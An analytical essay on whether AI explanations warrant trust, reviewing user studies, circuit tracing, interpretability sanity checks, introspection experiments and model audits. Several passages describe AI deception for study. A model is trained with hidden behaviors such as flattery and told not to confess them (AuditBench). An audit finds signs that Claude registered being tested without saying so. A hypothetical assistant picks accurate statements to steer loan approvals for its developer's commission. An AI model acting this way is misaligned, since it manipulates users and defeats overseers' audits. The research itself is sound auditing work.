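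The proof also supports the theorem whether or not it describes how Claude found it. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems as the original. According to Rubinstein, six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. One version is more than 200 times as long as the other, so they can hardly both describe accurately how Claude reached the result, but a reader can use either one to check whether the theorem is true.

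Checkable explanations therefore give users grounds to believe an answer without relying on the system's past behavior. But this is not intrinsic trust in the system, because users need not know how the system reached the answer. It may not be trust in the system at all, since trust involves vulnerability to the system's actions, and a person who checks every answer is vulnerable mainly to mistakes in the checking.

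One valid proof shows that a system can produce a valid proof, but is little evidence that its next answer will be correct. A long series of checked answers is better evidence. If a system gives 100 answers and all of them pass, a user can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar questions is below about 3%. The resulting trust is extrinsic because it rests on a track record. That record includes only questions whose answers somebody could check, so the trust may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

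A valid argument reveals even less about a system's aims. Suppose a loan officer uses an assistant whose developer earns a commission on every approved loan. For each application, the assistant writes a page of accurate statements, choosing the ones that favor approval. The officer checks every statement on a hundred of these pages and finds no mistakes, but these checks don't reveal that the assistant selected the statements to steer the officer toward approval.

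A formal proof leaves less room for this because it has to establish a fixed statement completely, but few decisions outside mathematics can be proved this way. When a complete check is quick and easy, people have little need to trust the system. They need that trust most when checking is slow, difficult or impossible, which is also when they are most likely to rely on an explanation they can't verify.

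### Testing whether people's trust is warranted

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on whether people's trust follows the quality of explanations, which is a separate question from whether it should. The paper combines the results of 90 studies, mainly of systems other than generative AI, and finds a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared is 0.04).

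A stronger correlation would not necessarily have been better, because people might trust a system more after any fluent explanation, even a false one, and that extra trust would not be warranted. Two-thirds of the studies relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires, which record how much people say they trust a system but not whether that trust is warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues propose a more direct test of whether trust depends on the system's actual trustworthiness:

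1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with a source that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust in a model changes when its performance changes, the more of that trust was warranted. Suppose loan officers rate their trust in a credit model at 5 out of 7, and the bank then replaces it with a much worse model without telling them. If their rating falls to 3 after a month of use, a good part of their trust depended on the model's performance. If it stays at 5, their trust depended on something else, perhaps the polished screen. The experiment should also follow officers whose model stayed the same, because trust can drift for other reasons.

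This protocol tests trust in the model but not in its explanations, because officers might notice the extra defaults without reading a rationale. A matching test for explanations would keep the model and its answers the same and change only how faithful the explanations were. One group of officers would see rationales that named the factors behind each score, while another would see equally fluent rationales that named the wrong factors. If both groups trusted the model equally, their trust could not depend on the faithfulness of the explanations.

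Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment close to this in 2024. As Palod and colleagues summarize it, people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones. This isn't very surprising, because someone who sees a single explanation and can't probe the system has no way to tell a faithful explanation from a well-written false one. But it means that people's trust didn't come from the explanation's faithfulness, even when the explanation they saw was faithful.

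Technical training may not solve this problem. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics behind the models, were prone to unwarranted trust.

### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues used entrance-exam problems so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. Participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to verify the answer. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 payment.

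Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, *false trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and *accuracy* is the share of all answers that participants judged correctly. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

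| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 57.3% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 64.5% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 58.5% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

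Palod and colleagues write that the chains of thought were uninformative and increased false trust, but their results suggest the opposite. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answers, which Palod and colleagues attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points higher with the chains of thought, and every kind of explanation led to at least slightly higher accuracy than none.

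But the sample is too small to establish that improvement either. Each group made about 200 judgments. Even if these were all independent, the 6.6-point difference would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a gain of about 16 points. The uncertainty is larger than that because each person made eight judgments, which are not independent of each other.

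The same caution applies to showing people arguments for and against an answer, which Palod and colleagues recommend. People who saw these arguments accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw only the answers. But each group made only about 100 judgments, so the difference has a margin of error of around 14 points. Showing both sides is sensible and may well work, but this experiment can't confirm that it does.

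Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful, compared with 56.5% of the chains of thought, the lowest share for any type of explanation. The chains of thought were at least part of DeepSeek-R1's process, but a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterward, so they could not have been reports of how R1 reached its answers.

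When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and their accuracy was 55.8%. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and their accuracy rose to 66.7%. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful chains were wrong. Perhaps R1 wrote more confusing reasoning when it was failing. If so, a reader's confusion would be a useful clue that the answer was wrong, but it would have little to do with understanding the model.

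Explanations seemed to help most when participants said they could not immediately solve the problem. Among those who said they did not know how to solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with a chain of thought. Those who said they knew the answer were 80.0% accurate without any explanation. Partial checking was probably still possible for participants who didn't know how to solve the problem, since someone who can't solve a physics problem may spot an arithmetic slip in a solution. The result is therefore not clear evidence that explanations work without checking. These subgroups are also even smaller than the full groups.

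### When readers could find the mistake

Some earlier researchers concluded that explanations help only when people can use them to verify an answer, and that people verify only when it takes little effort. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, built on this work by testing which explanation formats make mistakes easiest to find. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, then planted a single mistake in some of the solutions. Each mistake was one a careful reader could find, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

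Fifty people looked for the mistakes and later chose the format they preferred. The table shows four of the formats. A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a sound solution.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Planted errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
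| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People were best at finding mistakes in the plain chain of thought, although slightly more preferred a solution that began with a plan. Each error-finding percentage comes from fewer than 50 judgments, so small differences between formats mean little. Participants saw all six versions of the same problem, some flawed and some sound. A wrong number is easier to notice when another version has the right one, so 95.5% is probably higher than a user would achieve with a single explanation.

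The mismatch between preference and performance is a reason to be careful with studies that measure only opinions. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) divides a model's reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its own goal, premises and partial result. Users can click on a step to see what it depends on, or correct it and have the model continue from there. Participants rated this format as more useful and easier to use than ordinary chains of thought. Their ratings don't show that they would catch more mistakes with it, although it sounds well suited to checking.

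In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied moral judgments about everyday situations, which are harder to check than arithmetic. Each of 800 participants saw a picture with a short description, an AI's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. Park and colleagues had edited some of the reasoning to add a contradiction or an invented detail, or to leave out a step. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

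| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The different detection rates fit what a reader has to do to find each flaw. A reader can see a contradiction in the text and check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice a missing step, the reader has to think of something that isn't there. Park and colleagues also found that omissions, the flaw people were worst at spotting, were the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of six models of this kind.

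Park and colleagues emphasize that people's trust mostly reflected whether they agreed with the verdict. Trust and agreement correlated at 0.82, and people who agreed more were less likely to report an error. But noticing an error is a good reason to agree less, so the link between agreement and error reports doesn't show that agreement made people careless.

Their results are also more encouraging than this emphasis suggests. Trust was about a point lower when the reasoning contained an invented detail, and even a missing step lowered it by 0.37. Researchers would hope to see these drops in a test of warranted trust, but Park and colleagues changed how sound the reasoning was, not how faithful. Participants also had to look for errors before they rated their trust, which probably made them more critical than ordinary users.

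The effect of tone is harder to excuse. Reasoning with phrases such as "without doubt" reduced participants' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with more neutral wording. It barely changed their stated trust, so a developer who measured only trust would have missed the effect.

Being able to check an explanation helps only if people check it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to evaluate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores.

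People generally trusted the accurate scores more and moved further from the inaccurate ones, so they were using the CVs to some extent. Explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. When the scores were inaccurate, people who had explanations stayed closer to them than people who had none. The explanations seem to have made the inaccurate scores more convincing, even though participants had the evidence against those scores.

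The results may differ from those of the planted-error experiment because the participants had different tasks. Lim and colleagues asked participants to find a mistake, and each mistake was in a particular line. Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants to evaluate the applicant, and no single line of an explanation proves that a suitability score is too low. A loan officer's work is much more like the second task. The officer could compare the rationale with the application, but a rationale that reads well may make that seem unnecessary.

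## Evidence from inside the model

A loan officer can check a monthly payment with a calculator, but "I relied mainly on the size of the loan" is a claim about the model's own computation. According to the third premise of the argument for collapse, the only reason to believe such a claim is that similar explanations have matched behavior in the past. A short decision tree is a clear counterexample. Suppose a bank uses this one:

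1. If the loan is more than half of the applicant's income, flag the application.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant missed a payment in the past two years, flag it.
3. Otherwise, approve it.

If the bank actually uses this decision tree, the explanation is the model itself, and an officer who reads it doesn't need a record of its results. The officer can see that age never affects a decision, even for applicants unlike anyone who has applied before, whereas ten thousand past decisions could only show that this is likely.

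A large language model isn't readable in this way, even when its developer publishes all of its parameters. Meta does this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 8 billion, so an officer could in principle work through the calculation by hand. After billions of multiplications, the officer would know the model's next word but not why the model produced it. The tree makes sense because each step is about something the officer already understands, such as a missed payment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that developers train standard language models for prediction. Anyone trying to explain a finished model therefore has to assume it contains some readable structure and then try to recover it.

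### Tracing a computation

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way to look for this structure. It has four stages:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. This substitute works with *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as passages about Texas.
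2. For a single prompt, they add a correction for everything the substitute gets wrong, so that its output exactly matches the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as a graph. They then remove the least important parts, which typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behavior it explained.
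4. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a group of features, and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last stage is needed because a substitute can produce the right output in the wrong way, just as the bank's table program gave the same results as its rule program. The corrections in the second stage are also substantial. Without them, the best substitute for a small test model predicted the same next word as the model only about half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest cases.

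*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not explain that answer, although the graph suggested that the model also used that link.

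Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their best graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes as given how the model moves information from one word to another, so it can't explain why the model used one part of the prompt and not another.

### How a model added 36 and 59

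Most people who add 36 and 59 on paper add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed two routes running side by side:

- On the rough route, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the precise route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

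The model answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its own way of adding during training, without anyone describing it. If so, its explanation is a good description of how people add, but the model would give it whether or not it added that way itself.

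The researchers' clearest test of the precise route used a different prompt. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so volume 36 came out in a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When they replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, but it doesn't confirm every step of the account of 36 + 59. The graph is incomplete, so it can't exclude a carrying step that it leaves out, though the two routes are enough to produce the answer without one.

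Researchers have found related methods in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers and can also find the month six months after August. These accounts may be compatible with Anthropic's, since the models differ and a position on a circle of ten digits could also encode "ends in 5". But they show how much a computation's description can depend on the units researchers choose.

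### Three meanings of "behavior"

A defender of the collapse thesis could point out that these experiments observe behavior too, because the researchers change something and look at the answer. Whether that helps the thesis depends on what "behavior" means. It could mean:

- *ordinary outputs*, which are the model's answers to inputs that a user could type;
- *outputs under intervention*, which are its answers after researchers alter its internal states; or
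- *anything measurable* about the system.

If "behavior" means anything measurable, the thesis is close to trivial, because reading the bank's decision tree or listing every parameter of a network would count as observing behavior. People who believe that understanding is a separate ground for trust don't usually claim that it requires no observation.

If "behavior" means only ordinary outputs, the thesis is a substantial claim, and the addition example counts against it. Carrying the 1 and combining a rough sum with a last digit both give 95, so correct sums alone can't show which method the model used. Its mistakes might offer a clue, but the researchers identified the method without them.

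Outputs under intervention are the difficult case. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the bank's rule program from its table program, but suppose a tester can edit the programs' memory. The rule program stores the number 0.5, for half of income. Changing that one number to 0.4 flags another 2,040 applications. In the table program, no single edit can change more than one result. The tester is still looking at outputs, but can learn from them how each program works.

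A defender of the thesis could therefore say that trust from explanations rests on outputs under intervention. That is reasonable, but it gives up much of what made the thesis interesting. The thesis seemed to imply that no evidence for an explanation could be better than a long record of the system's answers. Interventions provide evidence about the process that such a record can't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning, similarly distinguishes a behavioral description, which summarizes how inputs relate to outputs, from a mechanistic explanation, which is an attempt to name the intermediate variables that produce this relation. Researchers test a mechanistic explanation by intervening on those variables.

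However, several incompatible explanations can fit the same intervention experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce an answer on their own. If researchers switch one off, another may take over, and the answer stays the same even though the first mechanism normally contributes to it.

### When an interpretability tool misleads

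The best reply from a defender of the collapse view is that researchers accept an interpretability tool because it has given the right result in cases where they already knew the answer. If so, trusting what the tool shows about a model still depends on a track record, though it is the tool's and not the model's.

There are good reasons to demand such a record. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis methods found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for most of the main methods of looking inside AI systems. Researchers have applied these methods to networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing, and obtained plausible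 explanations.

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for breaking a model's internal states into labeled features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could count how many the tool found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Yet these three designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers might take as a sign of success.

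Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding part of each autoencoder at or near random values. If the usual tests could identify meaningful features, these constrained versions should have done much worse than normal ones. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal versions. On a test of whether changing a feature changes only the intended fact, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The constrained versions weren't completely random, since in one of them each feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting point. Even so, the result seriously weakens the case for trusting a feature because its label makes sense.

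Even a successful intervention on a feature doesn't prove that the feature is a unit the model itself uses. Circuit tracing relies on a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, so its labels need the same caution. The Dallas experiment shows that the replaced features carried information about which state was involved, but it is weaker evidence that "Texas" is a unit the model itself uses.

### The comparison with microscopes

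A similar argument would apply to microscopes. Biologists trust a microscope partly because it has shown familiar objects correctly, but the evidence that a particular patient has a parasite comes from that patient's slide, not from earlier slides.

The record for AI tools also differs from the one in premise 3, which consists of explanations that have matched behavior. Korznikov and colleagues tested their tools against features they had put into the data themselves, so they compared the tools' findings with a known structure rather than with anyone's behavior. A tool that did well on enough such tests would have a record of being right about processes. A defender could revise the premise to say that the only reason to believe an explanation is a record of some sort, but the premise would then apply to most scientific instruments, with little in it specific to AI explanations.

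The comparison with microscopes also makes the AI tools seem better supported than they are. Biologists understand the optics and can usually confirm what they see by a different method. Interpretability researchers have a weaker theory of why their tools should work, and most of the systems they understand well enough to check the tools against are small or artificial. Their findings are more convincing when independent evidence confirms them.

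### What internal evidence added to an audit

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 included a case with this kind of confirmation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool the auditors used. One language model receives the numbers that make up Claude's internal state at a particular word and writes a description of them. A second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the internal state.

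An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the tool's descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before Claude wrote in it. These descriptions led the auditors to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. The auditors could check these faulty examples directly, whether or not the tool's descriptions were accurate.

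The tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so. An auditor who only read Claude's responses would have missed this. The evidence is less direct, because nobody can check what a model believes. But the descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. Both differences would be expected if the tool was detecting something real.

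The tool's descriptions are also text from a language model, so the argument for collapse applies to them too. They usually get the general subject right but sometimes include false details, such as naming a king the prompt never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring words and check important findings by other methods. Used this way, the tool suggests what to investigate, and most of the grounds for belief come from the results of those investigations.

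Access to a model's internals doesn't always help. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, and to avoid confessing to it. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it identified the behavior.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
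| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Adjusting internal states to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that use internals did help with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. But the three best tools overall did not use internals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with planted biases in a clinical setting. All three internal methods helped an auditor find biases about race, but altering internal states made the auditor worse at finding biases about age. Questioning models without using their internals worked best on those that often stated their bias.

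These contests favor questioning to some extent, because a hidden tendency to flatter concerns the model's outputs, so an investigator can expose it with the right prompt. Prompting could not have shown whether Claude carried the 1. Even so, anyone who wants to know *what* a model will do should probably start by testing its behavior.

### Introspection

Introspection would fall between a report and a measurement. The model would write the report, as it does any other explanation, but the report would depend on the internal state that it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for it:

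- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description causally depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** This dependence runs through the model's internals. A model that reads its own earlier answers and infers that something is odd doesn't qualify.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model internally registers the fact about its state before reporting it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and it says "I am thinking about love", it may only have followed the urge to say the word.

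The explanation about carrying the 1 is inaccurate. A description can also be accurate without being grounded, as when a model describes itself as a neural network because that description appeared in its training text. Grounding resembles the test for warranted trust, which is that the user's trust should change when the system's trustworthiness changes.

To test for grounding, Lindsey created a model's internal state himself so that he would know it in advance. He recorded the model's activity after asking it to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activity for other words, which left a pattern representing dust. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its internal states and asked whether it noticed anything.

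With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. Commercial Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But most trials failed. In one where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

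A second experiment is closer to the explanations people ask for. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When they also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier internal states, it accepted the word as intended. So the model's account of its own action depended partly on those states. But the claim that it had intended the word was false, since the researchers had chosen it. The model resembled the people who explained why they preferred a photograph they had rejected.

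Lindsey stresses that the ability is unreliable and doesn't claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly. A model that correctly reports an injected thought may also invent details about it, such as how the thought "feels".

### What the critics tested

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such experiments need stricter controls. They criticize a study in which Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal states. After seeing some labeled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences quite well, so it seemed to have access to its own states. But Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well or better using only the input, before the model had processed it. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that a sentence's meaning no longer predicted its label, the model did little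 better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

An injected thought doesn't appear in the input, so this objection doesn't apply to Lindsey's experiment. But a model could succeed there by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has altered its internal states. In the original trials, the unusualness and the alteration always occurred together. Singh and colleagues separated them by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its internal states.

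The open models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's original result, but they also often described the gaslight trials as injections. The researchers then added an option for reporting a strange prompt, in case its absence had caused this, but the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Llama tended to report an injection, and Qwen nothing unusual.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Claude, which might do better, because outsiders have no access to its internals. They conclude only that the existing evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, and they doubt that accurate reports alone ever could. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too large might be very accurate, but few people would say it was monitoring itself.

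For someone deciding whether to believe a model, this last point may matter less than it seems. A car's oil light doesn't represent its own state either, but drivers are right to rely on it if it depends on the oil pressure. The gaslight result is more worrying because it concerns what the reports depend on, and a driver learns little about the oil from a light that comes on for any fault.

### The path from an internal state to a report

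Later studies looked for the mechanism behind such reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten places in a prompt and asked three open models to name the place or answer "none". The text was the same every time, so the models couldn't get the answer from it. They averaged 54%, 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten places, but the researchers had selected these concepts because the models located them well.

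Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The gate heads influence whether the model reports a change, and the router heads help determine which place it names. When the researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one place and the router heads values from an injection at another, the model usually named the second place. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values made the model more likely to answer "none".

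This shows that a report can depend on a specific internal change through a path that researchers can find and interrupt. Zou and colleagues count that as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, even if the model is only detecting an anomaly, so part of their disagreement with the critics is about what the term means. Zou and colleagues didn't include a gaslight condition. Reporting where someone tampered with a state is also much less than explaining a decision.

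Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau studied a model's reports about its own decisions in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026). They trained the open model Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random hidden preferences about five attributes, such as noise and price. The model saw only which choices were right, but the researchers later asked it how much weight it gave each attribute.

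Early in training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices poorly, at 0.25. Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 matched pairs of models, one that reported accurately and one that didn't, and measured how much each model used the same internal components for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

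This directly challenges premise 3, because the measure provides evidence about faithfulness without anyone reading the reports or comparing them with choices. But the researchers could tell what a high score meant only because they had already sorted the models into two groups by comparing reports with choices. They acknowledge that validating any internal measure requires some cases where the truth is known. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular model's reports are faithful. A defender of the collapse thesis can fairly say that the researchers needed behavior to calibrate the measure, though not to obtain each new score.

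### Who can have this ground

The officer with the three-line decision tree can have intrinsic trust without help, but hardly anyone can do the same with a language model, because tracing one answer takes special training, software and access to the model's internals. Nearly everyone who knows how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 learned it from Anthropic. Jacovi and colleagues would class any trust these people gain from it as extrinsic, since they are relying on experts.

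However, what the expert passes on matters. An officer who hears only that an auditor approved a credit model learns nothing about how it works. The auditor might instead explain that the model compares the loan with income, then checks for missed payments, and that altering either step changed the scores as expected. If the officer understands this and agrees with the model's reasoning, the trust seems to be intrinsic, although the officer is still relying on the auditor's word.

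The officer also needs to know which cases the explanation covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* stresses that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a particular behavior and set of examples, so an explanation of how the model handles ordinary home loans may not hold for a loan to a business venture. Experts also simplify their explanations. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own diagrams as highly distilled, subjective simplifications, and a version for bank staff would have to leave out much more.

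If the model is open, the bank can at least hire a second expert to repeat the first one's experiments. But only the developer and the people it admits can repeat experiments on a closed model, so the bank has to take the developer's word for the findings, even though the developer is selling the model and often built the tools used to study it.

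## Whether trust from behavior needs an understanding of the process

A bank that has to take a developer's word about a model's internals can still test the model. It can score last year's applications, see who repaid and count the mistakes, all without knowing how the model works. According to the collapse thesis, every explanation ultimately depends on evidence of this kind. But the bank wants to know about next year's applicants, and there is an argument that a record of past results can't support trust in new cases on its own:

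1. A good record supports trust in a new case only if that case resembles the tested ones in the ways that matter.
2. Which ways matter depends on what the model responds to when it produces an answer.
3. So anyone who relies on the record must know or assume something about the process.

Suppose the bank changes the layout of its application form. The model's past record is still good evidence if the model uses only the figures on the form, but it may be worthless if the model also relies on the layout. The bank can't tell which from the record, because every application in it used the old form.

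### What a test has to assume

Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions that people make when they use data to validate a model:

- The data accurately represents its source. The labels are correct, for example, and the mix of cases is representative.
- The source changes very little over time.
- The metric represents the contract, so a good result implies that the model can keep the contract, and a bad result implies that it can't.

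The assumptions about the source mostly concern borrowers, whom the bank can investigate without knowing anything about the model. The assumption about the metric is different, because it fails if a model can score well in a way unrelated to the contract. Choosing a metric is also hard. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures that capture different aspects of it, and Jacovi and colleagues note that no solution satisfies them all.

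No source of data is ideal either. Cases from after deployment are the most realistic, but nobody controls which ones occur. Developers can design a test set around a particular contract, such as not discriminating by race, but it will be less realistic.

A bank doesn't need to understand a model to estimate its average accuracy on a pool of applications, provided the bank can sample the pool at random. Suppose it picks 1,000 applications at random from a large pool, and the model gets 950 right. The bank can then be 95% confident that the model's accuracy across the whole pool is between about 93% and 96%. The same calculation would work for a lookup table, because random selection makes the tested cases resemble the rest on average, even in respects nobody has thought of. But the bank can't sample next year's applicants, and a hospital can't sample the patients of other hospitals that might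 later adopt its model.

As Hume pointed out, every prediction assumes that things will go on much as before, and people can expect the sun to rise without understanding astronomy. A skeptic could object that the argument therefore has little to do with AI in particular. But people have a good sense of which changes wouldn't affect a sunrise, and they often lack one for AI models, which can depend on features that nobody expected.

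### An X-ray model that relied on lettering

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported AI systems that could detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks in the same way to find out what such systems learn. Their 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while their more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources could therefore help a network separate positive images from negative ones, even if it had nothing to do with the disease. Researchers call a model's reliance on such a coincidence *shortcut learning*.

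The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original ones, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

Testing at other hospitals showed that much of what the networks had learned didn't carry over, but it didn't identify what they had learned. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the networks were too complex or the disease was harder to see in the Spanish X-rays. Simpler models had the same problem, and the performance gap remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results made a shortcut the most likely explanation but didn't identify the shortcut.

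The researchers then inspected the networks using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These letters differed in style between the sources.

To check this, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the odds.

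The researchers formed a suspicion by inspection and confirmed it with a behavioral test. Someone who already suspected the letters could have swapped them without a saliency map, but the drop in performance gave no reason to suspect letters in particular.

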